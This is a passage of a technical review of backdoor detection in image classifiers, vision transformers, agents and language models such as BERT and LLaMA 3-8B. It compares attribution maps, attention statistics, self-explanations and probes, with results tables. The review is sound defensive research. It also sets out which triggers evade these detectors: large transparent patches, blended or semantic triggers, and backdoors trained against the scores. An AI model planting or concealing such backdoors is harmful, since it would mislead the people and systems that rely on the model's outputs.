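| Everyday objects, not tampered with | Printed patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% of 541 frames | 9.8% of 610 frames |

The road-sign network, which came from the BadNets work, is the closest match to the roadside camera but gave the worst results. Chou and colleagues attribute this to coarse maps. Grad-CAM used a 12 by 12 grid in this network, compared with 16 by 16 in the face network, so the region it cut out was more likely to include parts of the sign around the flower. ResNet-18's 7 by 7 grid is even coarser.

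The patch in the banana test was an adversarial example, not a backdoor trigger. A SentiNet alarm is therefore evidence that something in the image controls the label, but not that the model has a backdoor. The face test used only 400 clean images, so its one false alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. Each check took about 2.5 seconds with a server GPU, so a small camera could check only a sample of its frames.

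### Removing the region and classifying again

A self-driving car approaching a sign needs a label for it, which an alarm doesn't provide. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) instead cleans every image, suspicious or not. It scales the Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1, blanks out everything above a threshold, and has a second network fill the hole with plausible content. The original network then classifies the repaired image. A trigger sticker removed this way can no longer activate the backdoor, and if the hole contained the letters of a stop sign instead, the filled image should still look enough like a stop sign.

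Removing the region without filling it in lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. Doan and colleagues trained the second network on unlabelled clean images with holes of random size and position. For each task, they set the threshold to remove as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%.

| Images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
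|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

These are strong results, although the experimenters added the triggers digitally instead of photographing them in a street. The triggers included flowers, Post-it notes, a flag badge and a facial tattoo. Splitting a trigger into several pieces barely helped the attacker, whose success rate still fell to 0.32%. Large triggers reduced accuracy more. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German sign, only 1.93% of attacks succeeded, but the repaired images were missing so much that accuracy fell to 80.61%.

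The hardest case was a trigger that worked only for certain people. Doan and colleagues built a face network in which the trigger was meant to affect 50 of the 170 identities. Februus reduced the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, and lowering it further would have reduced accuracy. This is possibly because the wrong label depends on the trigger and the face together, so the map may split the attribution between them. Such a trigger would also be a problem for SentiNet. If a sticker affects only stop signs, and 5 of the 100 test images show stop signs, pasting the sticker onto all 100 would change about 5 labels.

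Februus added 6 to 30 ms per image on a desktop GPU. A small device would also need memory for the second network.

### How often explanation methods find a known trigger

SentiNet and Februus both depend on Grad-CAM, but their results reflect the quality of both its maps and the steps that follow. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) evaluated explanation maps separately from those later steps. They planted the triggers themselves, so they knew which pixels had caused each wrong label. They trained backdoors into 36 copies of three image classifiers and ran seven explanation methods on 100 test images.

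For each map, they drew a box around the most important region and measured how well it overlapped with the trigger. They also replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original image and checked whether this restored the correct label. The recovery rate is the share of images for which it did. The table gives recovery rates for square triggers at random positions, the most realistic case for a sticker in a street. In a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the small trigger covers about 0.8% of the area and the large one about 7%.

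| Method | VGG-16, 20-pixel trigger | VGG-16, 60-pixel trigger | ResNet-50, 20-pixel trigger | ResNet-50, 60-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 92% | 84% | 45% | 71% |
| Grad-CAM | 51% | 22% | 97% | 47% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 82% | 91% | 85% | 87% |
| Occlusion | 68% | 9% | 92% | 15% |
| LIME | 93% | 68% | 98% | 69% |

No method performed best in every case. LIME had the best recovery rate for 8 of the 18 models with a single target label and 14 of the 18 with eight, but it needs many passes through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a more detailed gradient map, gave the most consistent results in this part of the experiment. Occlusion nearly failed on large triggers, probably because a large trigger still works when one part of it is covered.

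Grad-CAM's results depended on the network. On ResNet-50 its box was usually far too big, so its overlap with a small trigger was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the box contained the whole trigger, and recovery was almost perfect. On VGG-16 Grad-CAM tended to highlight a small area inside the trigger, and the rest of the trigger still controlled the label. A larger box is therefore safer for a defence like Februus, as long as the second network can fill in the removed area. Lin and colleagues also found cases where a box matched the trigger almost perfectly but a few leftover pixels still produced the wrong label.

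The recovery rates overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because a real defender doesn't have the original image to copy pixels from. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because Lin and colleagues scored only images that contained a trigger.

*Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why integrated gradients and related methods miss triggers. Two are familiar: a black baseline hides black pixels, and the model's output score has already levelled off along much of the path. The third is that these methods score each pixel separately, although a trigger may work only in combination with its surroundings. In the paper's example, a patch at the top right of a picture changes the label from "tree" to "forest", but the same patch at the bottom right has no effect.

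Xplain keeps the formula for integrated gradients but computes the gradients at different points. For an image $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the points are

$$p(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x' + g(x))\bigr), \qquad g(x) = x + \varepsilon x$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel. The noise keeps the score changing along the path, and the extra $x'$ is meant to keep the baseline's influence from fading. On ordinary photographs, this gave better maps. In one test, the experimenters start with a blurred image and restore the most important pixels first, and a good map brings the right answer back early. Xplain scored 27.6, 24.2 and 55.9 on three sizes of ResNet, while integrated gradients scored 19.7, 16.1 and 31.6.

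Xplain still can't highlight a pure black sticker against a black baseline because it keeps the factor $(x_i - x_i')$. With that baseline, the path also ends at roughly twice the image plus noise, so the attributions need not add up to the change in score for the real image, and the error check from the previous section no longer applies.

In the most interesting trigger test, Kumari and colleagues trained a network to detect a decoy patch without changing its answer, and to change its answer only when a second patch, the trigger, appeared. The decoy alone caused an error in 0.02% of cases and the trigger in 98.35%. When both were in the image, the four older methods gave the decoy too much weight. In another network, neither patch had much effect alone, but the attack succeeded 98.94% of the time when both were present, and only Xplain's map reflected this. Kumari and colleagues judged the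 maps by eye and don't report how many triggers Xplain found or how often it would wrongly flag a clean image. Their work is good evidence that a bright patch on a map isn't always the trigger, but weaker evidence that Xplain would be a reliable detector.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. They cut the image into square patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch influences the result. Every layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights.

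Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found that explanation maps located triggers much better in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. They covered each map's brightest spot with a black square the size of the trigger. On the transformer ViT-Base, the attack success rate fell from 61.4% to 16.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. On the convolutional ResNet-50, the attack success rate rose from 34.8% to 37.2%, and clean accuracy fell by about 10 points.

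The ResNet result seems to contradict Februus, which also used convolutional networks, but the backdoors were quite different. Doan and colleagues trained their networks on images with visible triggers until every attack worked, whereas Subramanya and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using poisoned images in which the trigger was invisible. The weaker link between trigger and label may have made the trigger harder to locate with Grad-CAM. Subramanya and colleagues' defence also assumes that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size.

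The most recent test needs no separate explanation step. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, used the attention weights that a transformer computes anyway. On a clean image, different heads usually look at different places. A visible patch trigger can pull nearly all of them to the same spot. To measure this, let $a_h$ be the list of attention weights that head $h$ gives to the image patches, scaled to add up to 1. For a layer with $H$ heads, the consistency score is the average similarity between pairs of heads:

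$$c = \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}} \sum_{h < h'} \frac{a_h \cdot a_{h'}}{\lVert a_h \rVert \, \lVert a_{h'} \rVert}$$

The similarity between two heads is 0 if they attend to entirely different patches and 1 if both attend only to the sticker. DetectViT takes the highest value across all layers.

A faint pattern blended over the whole image makes some heads spread their attention widely and others focus on a few patches, rather than pulling every head to one place. DetectViT therefore also computes the entropy of each head's attention, which measures how widely it is spread, and the variance of this entropy across heads. A head that attends to only one patch has an entropy of 0, and one that attends equally to four patches has an entropy of 1.39. The variance across these two heads is 0.48, whereas two heads with equal spread would have a variance of 0.

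An image counts as suspicious if either score is more than three standard deviations above that score's mean on 128 clean images from an unrelated collection.

| Attack | Type of trigger | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch | 100% | 1.58% |
| TrojViT | Patches | 90.8% | 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100% | 0.17% |
| BadVision | Blended over the image | 96.0% | 3.00% |

The consistency score missed the blended trigger entirely, so every detection came from the entropy score. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) traces triggers from layer to layer and reports that fixed patches and stealthy, distributed triggers also differ in how the model processes them internally. A defender who looks only for a bright spot is therefore likely to miss distributed triggers.

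DetectViT suits small devices better than the older defences because it adds almost nothing to the forward pass, and two of the attacks targeted small models from the DeiT family. But it needs the attention weights, which a model compiled for an NPU may not return, and a special summary token, which some vision transformers don't have. An attacker who knew the scores could train a backdoor to evade them, but when Huang and colleagues tried this, the backdoors that escaped detection succeeded at most 35% of the time.

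### Explanations that a language model writes

A language model can explain its answer in words. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, tested whether a backdoor shows up in such explanations. Their main model was LLaMA 3-8B, whose 8 billion weights would take about 4 GB at 4 bits each, small enough for a phone with plenty of memory. In one experiment, they trained it to label any film review ending in "random" as positive. They then had it complete a sentence explaining why the review was positive or negative.

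For clean reviews, the explanations pointed to relevant words such as "bleak". For reviews with the trigger, the model's answer was wrong, and about 17% of the explanations named the trigger, which would reveal it to a defender. For example, one explanation was that the review "mentions 'random' which is a fun word". Most of the explanations that didn't name the trigger gave weak or false reasons.

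GPT-4o, a larger language model, graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The backdoored model's explanations averaged 4.09 on clean reviews and 1.96 on reviews with the trigger. Scores for a model without the backdoor fell from 3.82 to 3.30, so adding an odd word accounts for only a small part of the drop. Explanations also got worse when the trigger was a whole sentence or a grammatical pattern. A grammatical pattern has no single word for an attribution map to highlight, so written explanations may help detect some triggers that maps would miss.

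Ge and colleagues also built detectors. Given five examples, GPT-4o separated explanations of clean and triggered inputs with 97.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 96.5% for a different trigger on film reviews and 82% on a collection of tweets. The 97.5% figure may be too high, because the texts included the review itself and every example of a backdoored model contained the word "random", so GPT-4o could have done well by looking for that word. The result with a different trigger suggests that it picked up more than this. A simple statistical classifier based on the model's confidence at each layer did slightly better, at 98.8%, but it needs access to the model's internal values.

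A bigger uncertainty is whether the method detects backdoors or just wrong answers. Any model might give a poor justification for an ordinary mistake, so comparing mostly correct answers with deliberately wrong ones can't show which of these the method detects. An alarm about a badly justified answer could still be useful to a phone's owner, but it wouldn't show that someone had tampered with the model.

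Generating 500 explanations took about an hour on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU, or about 7.2 seconds each. A phone would probably take longer, and it would also have to send each explanation to a larger model for grading or run a classifier on its own model's internal values. That might be acceptable for an occasional important decision, but not for every message.

### Triggers that suit the idea

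Attribution maps work best when the trigger is small, confined to one place, visible, and effective on almost any image. The yellow sticker has all four properties. Attackers who want a physical trigger have some reason to choose a similar one, because the trigger must still work when distance and lighting change.

Larger triggers are harder for SentiNet to distinguish from objects that merely cover the scene, and they leave Februus too much of the image to fill in. Chou and colleagues found that a partly transparent patch covering more than 35% of the image could escape detection and still succeed 90% of the time. A pattern blended over the whole image leaves no region to cut out. DetectViT caught one such trigger by comparing attention heads rather than locating the pattern.

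Semantic triggers consist of ordinary content, such as a mug, so a person may see nothing odd in a map that correctly highlights one. SentiNet's paste test could still expose the trigger, since a mug that changes the label of every image it is pasted onto is suspicious. But rain or evening light can't be pasted onto other images. Huang and colleagues say that DetectViT can't defend against triggers made of natural features, and that other tests of single inputs share this limit.

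### False alarms over a day

A camera that checks 10 frames a second checks 864,000 a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise 8,640 false alarms a day. If a marked sign appeared in 10 of that day's frames and the detector caught all of them, only about one alarm in 865 would be real. Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 0.0001%.

| Test | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day at 10 frames a second |
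|---|---|---|
| SentiNet, faces | 0.25% | 2,160 |
| SentiNet, road signs | 13.1% | about 113,000 |
| DetectViT, BadCLIP | 0.17% | about 1,470 |
| DetectViT, TrojViT | 5.94% | about 51,300 |

To reduce false alarms, Chou and colleagues suggest a majority vote over 10 frames, which gave the right result throughout their banana videos. If each frame has a 9.8% chance of a false alarm, as in those videos, and errors in different frames are independent, the chance that at least 6 of 10 frames raise a false alarm is about 0.013%. A day contains 86,400 groups of 10 frames, so the camera would raise about 11 false alarms a day instead of 84,700.

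But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so their errors are not independent. If a poster behind the sign causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. In the worst case, all 10 frames in a group give the same result, and voting leaves about 8,500 false alarms a day. The real number would lie between 11 and 8,500, and the clean banana video, with only 61 groups of 10 frames, is too short to narrow it down. The owner could merge repeated alarms about the same poster, but would then need a way to avoid ignoring a sticker that stays in view as long. Voting also takes a second, which may be as long as the sign is in view from a passing car.

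Raising the threshold is another way to reduce false alarms, but it misses more triggers. The DetectViT experiments show the size of this trade-off, because changing the set of clean calibration images changes the thresholds but not the scores. For the blended trigger, one set gave 98% detection with 9.15% false alarms, and another gave 91% with 0.16%. The second setting would still produce about 1,400 false alarms a day.

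The thresholds are also hard to set in advance. If the scores of clean images followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would produce false alarms on less than 0.15% of images for each score. In practice, the false alarm rate reached 20.33% for TrojViT when Huang and colleagues calibrated with 64 photographs of food. Footage from the camera itself should work better, provided it contains no triggers. Confirming a rate as low as one false alarm a day would take about three days of such footage without an alarm, and longer if the scene hardly changes.

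An owner could also reduce the work of handling each alarm by using a fast score such as DetectViT's to choose frames for a slower check like SentiNet's. At a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, the slower check would have to examine about 1,470 clean frames a day, which at 2.5 seconds each would take about an hour on a server GPU. Februus raises no alarms, but it lowers accuracy on clean German traffic signs by 1.65 percentage points, which would mean about 14,000 more wrong labels a day if every frame contained a sign.

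## Experiments that use explanations to inspect a whole model

A defender who checks the model itself, instead of every frame, must work without the trigger. One approach is to generate explanations for labels the network didn't choose, for example by mapping which parts of a clean stop sign would raise the "speed limit" score. If a backdoor makes the network label a stickered stop sign "speed limit", the map may highlight the spot where the sticker usually goes, even though this image has none.

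### A map for every label

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) builds a scan on this idea. The scan takes some clean images and computes a gradient map for every label the network can give. The maps explain the raw scores rather than the probabilities, because a label's probability can rise when only the other scores fall. The scan also drops negative gradients during the backward pass, so a map $M$ shows only what would raise the score.

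NeuronInspect then measures three features of each label's maps:

$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i,j} |M_{i,j}|, \qquad f_{\text{smooth}} = \lVert M * L \rVert_1, \qquad f_{\text{persistent}} = \lVert T(M_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(M_k) \rVert_1$$

The first adds up the brightness of the map. In the second, $L$ is a filter that responds where a pixel differs from its neighbours, so scattered dots score higher than one solid patch. In the third, $T$ turns each map into pure black and white, and $\oplus$ is "exclusive or". With two images, it counts the pixels that are bright in one map but not in the other. All three should be low for the attacker's target label, because a trigger is small, compact and always in the same place. (Taken literally, the third formula needs an even number of images. With an odd number, a pixel that is bright in every map counts as 1 instead of 0.)

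A weighted sum combines the features into one score per label. For traffic signs, persistence had ten times the weight of the other two. An outlier test then looks for a label with an unusually low score $f_c$:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|f_c - \text{median}|}{\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of all the scores from their median. Suppose five labels score 60, 90, 100, 110 and 125. The median is 100, the distances are 40, 10, 0, 10 and 25, and the MAD is 10. The label scoring 60 has an index of 4, above the threshold of 2, so the scan flags it. The label scoring 125 has an index of 2.5, but the scan flags only low scores.

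Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on 20 tampered traffic-sign networks, covering two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes. It flagged the target label and no other in all 20, with an index between 3.04 and 4.03 for that label. Neural Cleanse, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger, did so in 11 and did worst on large triggers. On four tampered digit networks, NeuronInspect's index was between 3.64 and 6.67. It also narrowly detected a faint trigger spread over the whole image, with an index of 2.24.

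These results provide little evidence about false alarms, because the tables include only one clean network for each task. The clean traffic-sign network had an index of 1.34, and the clean digit network had one of 1.77, uncomfortably close to 2.

The scan also depends heavily on the trigger staying in one place. In a test of each feature alone, brightness and smoothness found nothing, while persistence found the target label but also wrongly flagged two others. A sticker on a real stop sign appears at a different position and size in every frame as a car approaches, so a network trained on such images may not produce a steady patch. NeuronInspect detected backdoors with triggers in several corners, but each trigger position was fixed.

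NeuronInspect did badly in an independent test. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, tested it on ten tampered models for each of eight attacks. Its average index for the true target label ranged from 0.41 to 1.28, below the threshold for every attack, while Neural Cleanse averaged above 2 for six of the eight. The settings may explain part of the difference, since TrojanZoo gave persistence 100,000 times the weight of the other features. But a defender without a known backdoor to test against has no way to tell which weights would reveal one.

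*TrojanZoo* also measured how much a trigger changes the Grad-CAM map for the target label. In a tampered model, adding the trigger changed the map by 8.52%, compared with 0.12% in a clean model. The explanation can therefore change sharply when the trigger is present, even if a scan of clean images finds nothing.

### Units that a trigger may use

Explanations of labels the model didn't choose can also identify suspicious units inside the network. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) looked at the last layer of units before the class scores and found that the units a trigger relies on often respond to ordinary content too. In the roadside camera, for example, one unit might respond both to a yellow sticker and to the red ring of a speed limit sign. That unit would contribute to the "speed limit" score even on clean images, so a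 defender could find it without the sticker.

The method has three steps:

1. For each label $k$, it averages the attribution of each unit $z$ over a set $X$ of clean images and ranks the units by the result:

$$\alpha_k^z = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{Attr}(f(x), k, z)$$

2. It sets the top-ranked units to twice the highest activation in the layer, a few more at a time, and measures the network's accuracy on the clean images after each increase.
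3. It passes the accuracy curves for all the labels to a second network, which has learned from known clean and tampered models to tell them apart.

In a tampered model, a few units should be enough to push many images towards the target label, so accuracy should fall more steeply than in a clean model.

Sikka and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why a trigger would depend on so few units. An attacker wants the trigger to work despite small disturbances, such as a change in lighting. Let $\gamma_s$ be how strongly a group of units $s$ supports the intended label, and $\delta_w$ the largest effect of a disturbance on a unit. The average training update to the group's weights then satisfies

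$$\Delta_s \le \mathbb{E}\left[g'(\cdot)\,(\gamma_s - \delta_w)\right]$$

where $g'$, the slope of the loss function, is never negative. If $\gamma_s$ is smaller than $\delta_w$, training shrinks the weights towards zero, and only strong groups survive. However, the argument doesn't seem to use anything specific to triggers. Training a network to recognise ordinary signs despite disturbances should concentrate their features as well, so only experiments can show whether triggers stand out.

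Most of the test models came from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that released sets of clean and tampered models. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Test set | Models | Counterfactual attributions | Best other scanner tested |
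|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| TrojAI round 1, traffic signs | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TrojAI round 2, more varied | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3, trained to resist adversarial examples | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The method was clearly ahead only in round 2, and even there its AUC of 0.75 means it ranked one pair in four in the wrong order. In that round, the AUC was 0.83 for coloured-shape triggers but 0.65 for photo filters that change the whole image. It was 0.95 when the trigger worked on images from every class, 0.63 when it worked on two classes, and 0.55 when it worked on one. The attack on stop signs by Gu and colleagues works on one class, so the method did little better than guessing on the kind of backdoor most like the roadside camera's.

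The calculation might take very little compute on some networks. In a standard ResNet, only one layer of weights follows these units, so a unit's contribution to a raw class score is its activation times its weight. One forward pass per image would give the attributions for every label, and exciting a unit would require recalculating only the last layer. For 100 images, the forward passes would take the camera 2 seconds. Sikka and colleagues probably used a more elaborate calculation, because their two attribution methods gave different results in round 3 (0.72 and 0.66) and would have given the same results with this one. Nobody seems to have tested whether the simpler calculation detects backdoors as well.

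### Agents and language models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, includes a stronger result for agents, which are networks that choose actions. SRI International, the research institute behind the counterfactual method, studied agents trained to move through a simulated world containing lava. Its detector uses the Jacobian, which amounts to a gradient map for every action the agent could take, and the gradients of the agent's estimate of how well things will go. In one example, a clean agent had parts of the scene that counted against moving into the lava, while a tampered agent had none. A classifier trained on the Jacobians of known clean and tampered agents reached an AUC of 0.99. On a second set of agents in randomised environments, it reached 0.98 without adjustment.

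This is the best evidence here that explanations of clean inputs can expose a backdoor, and the tested models choose actions, as drones do. But both tests used versions of the same simple world, and the detector needed observations from long runs through it. A drone's camera records far more varied scenes, and its owner is unlikely to have a collection of tampered drone models to learn from.

SRI's work with text models used attention weights, here between words instead of image patches. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, examined BERT, an older language model small enough for a phone. They looked for attention heads in which most words attend mainly to the same word $t$:

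$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j A_{i,j} = t\right] > \alpha$$

The left side is the share of the $n$ words whose highest attention weight is on $t$, and $\alpha$ is a chosen threshold. In a clean film review, $t$ might be "brilliant" or a full stop. When Lyu and colleagues added a trigger word such as "entirely", the attention often moved to it. Among models trained on film reviews, 86% of tampered ones had at least one head whose attention shifted from punctuation or another separator to the trigger, compared with 1% of clean ones.

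Those percentages come from tests with the real trigger, but Lyu and colleagues also built a detector, AttenTD, that doesn't need it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 for AttenTD on four text datasets, and warns that an attacker who knows the method may be able to evade it. Like attribution maps, AttenTD is better suited to triggers made of one word or a short phrase than to triggers based on writing style.

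### When the defender already has a trigger

Other explanation work in TrojAI began with models whose triggers the researchers knew. It helps show how backdoors function, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat most of it.

At the US standards institute NIST, Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining poisoned AI models*, compared how fully clean and tampered networks use their units. They recorded whether each output of a unit was positive or not, which gives a pattern of ones and zeros, and counted how often each pattern occurred. One of their measures of utilisation is

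$$\eta = \frac{-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i}{\log_2 n}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of cases with pattern $i$ and $n$ is the number of possible patterns. If a unit could produce four patterns but produced only two, equally often, its utilisation would be 0.5.

Reese and colleagues examined one clean and three tampered networks and found ranges of utilisation that appeared only in the tampered ones, mainly in early layers. With so few networks, each trained on different traffic signs, the differences could be ordinary variation. They report no detection rate for the method. It is also far too demanding for a small device. Processing 2,500 images through one network took an average of 24 minutes on a large desktop GPU and used 140.6 GB of memory.

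Linear probes are much simpler. A researcher runs a language model on texts that activate the backdoor and texts that don't, and averages its internal values for each group. The probe is the difference between the averages, $w = \mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{inactive}}$. For a new text with internal values $h$, a high value of $w \cdot h$ suggests that the backdoor is active. In tests on 40 language models, Reese and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.935 for the best layer, and accuracy levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. The backdoor therefore leaves a clear internal trace when active, but a defender can't calculate $\mu_{\text{active}}$ without texts that activate it.

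Sparse autoencoders might avoid this problem because they learn a model's internal features without labels. In a trial with one clean and one tampered model, the researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features for each of 12 layers. They then compared texts containing the trigger "playfully" with texts containing a harmless word, "talkative". Both words changed the active features in similar ways, so the trial didn't identify a backdoor feature.

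The triggers that a scanner reconstructs often look like coloured noise. Another method, FEUD, uses image-generating AI to turn them into recognisable pictures. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify the triggers from eight options. They recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time but an elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time. The average over the 12 triggers with published results was 45%, against 12.5% for guessing. FEUD could help a camera's owner know what kind of sticker to look for in the street, but it doesn't improve detection.

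### What a defender must have

All the methods that work without a trigger need white-box access, and some need a good deal more.

| Method | Access to the model | Clean inputs | Known clean and tampered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronInspect | Gradients back to the image | A set of images | None |
| Counterfactual attributions | Values and attributions of the last units | Labelled images, 200 in the digit test | Hundreds |
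| Jacobians of agents | Gradients back to the observations | Observations from long runs | A training set of agents |

The collection of known models is the hardest requirement to meet. For each TrojAI round, Sikka and colleagues trained their detector on at least 800 models, half of them tampered. A camera owner couldn't produce these, but a manufacturer or a testing laboratory might. The training models would also need to be like the one under test, and there are no published results for NeuronInspect or the counterfactual method on 8-bit models.

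### Running the check overnight

A scan like NeuronInspect is too slow for every frame, but it doesn't have to keep up with the camera. With 43 traffic signs to choose from, 100 clean images and 40 ms for each gradient map, it takes

$$43 \times 100 \times 0.04 \text{ s} = 172 \text{ s}$$

or just under three minutes. The maps for one image can share a forward pass, which would reduce this to 88 seconds. Even if the camera continued to label 10 frames a second and used only the 80 ms gaps, the full 172 seconds of work would take about three and a half minutes. In contrast, explaining all 43 labels for a single frame takes 1.72 seconds, more than 20 times the gap.

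The real scan may take longer. NeuronInspect needed 54 seconds for 43 labels on a desktop GPU, so a camera 50 times slower would need 45 minutes for the same work. A network that took 3.2 seconds per forward pass, like the detector on the Coral board, would need 7.6 hours for 100 images, or 3.9 hours with shared forward passes. Either scan could run overnight if the device had enough memory for the backward pass.

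False alarms are less of a burden than they are for single frames, both because there are fewer checks and because the result stays the same as long as the model and the clean images do. A clean model with an index of 2.1 would raise the same false alarm every night on every camera that runs it, so the owner would need to investigate it only once. For the same reason, repeating the scan with the same model and images will not detect a backdoor that it missed the first time.

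Repeating the scan is therefore useful only if the model may have changed. If a camera's weights should never change, comparing them with an approved copy is a simpler way to detect a change. The scan is most useful before a new model or update goes into service, when a three-minute delay matters little and no one has yet acted on a wrong label. Repeated scans make more sense for devices with online learning, where the weights change legitimately and no approved copy exists.

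An attack on the running device may cause harm before the next scan. If someone alters the model just after a nightly check, the camera will label up to 864,000 frames before the next check. A Rowhammer attack changes the copy in memory, so the scan has to use that copy, and a restart would remove the evidence by reloading the original weights. Drones that learn in flight leave even less time. At 10 frames a second, a drone that updates its network after every 32 frames would do so more than 50 times during a 172-second scan. It could scan a frozen copy of the network, but it might fly into a marked obstacle before the scan finished.

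## Evidence that explanations can miss a backdoor

Most attackers in these experiments did not try to hide from explanations, and most researchers knew what kind of trigger they were looking for. A real defender may have neither advantage. A more basic weakness is that some explanation maps hardly depend on the model at all.

### Maps that barely depend on the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps after each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that reflected its reasoning should have changed completely. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with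 those of networks trained on the correct labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a gradient map that discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which uses guided backpropagation for its fine detail, also stayed the same. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a trained model.

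This casts some doubt on the good results Lin and colleagues got with Guided Grad-CAM. A sticker has sharp edges, so a map that favours edges may highlight it whether or not the model relies on it. Lin and colleagues scored only images with a trigger, so their test wouldn't have exposed that fault. NeuronInspect also discards negative gradients during the backward pass, which is one possible reason for its uneven results.

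Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. To the eye, the maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had lost their weights, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched. A model with two pixels shows how this can happen. Let the score be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with a bright pixel $x_1 = 1$ and a dark pixel $x_2 = 0.1$. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give each pixel its weight times its brightness:

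| Weights | Attribution of bright pixel | Attribution of dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: 0.5 and −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| Random: −0.3 and 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.06 |

Both signs have flipped, but the bright pixel dominates in both models. A map that shows only the size of each attribution would look almost the same for the two models, so a defender who uses integrated gradients should keep the signs.

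*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes the evidence on guided backpropagation less clear, arguing that the test results depend on the images. If an image contains a single object, a map can highlight the right place even if it doesn't depend on the model. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct one and passed the test. A stop sign with a sticker is closer to the two-object case.

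The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the similarity measure. After complete randomisation, the built-in map of *qZACH-ViT* had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, where 1 means the same pattern, so the map seemed to fail the test. But the overlap between the brightest 10% of patches before and after was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the randomisation test only as a supplementary diagnostic because of the test's known shortcomings.

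Passing a randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. Randomising a layer can change millions of weights, while a Rowhammer attack may flip one bit and leave clean accuracy almost intact. An explanation map that changes when a layer is randomised could easily look the same after such an attack.

### Not knowing what to look for

A map that reflects the model still helps the defender only if it shows something they can recognise as wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem using shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the task. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child in the pre-puberty group and trained a network to estimate bone age.

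They then added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups and measured how often its prediction changed to "pre-puberty", which is the same calculation as an attack success rate. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if the rate exceeded 85%, and as clean if it stayed below 10% for every shortcut and class. The other two shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background, and the other two tasks were grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds.

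The table compares maps for the hand X-rays using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal map highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.

| Maps compared | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
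|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clean network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
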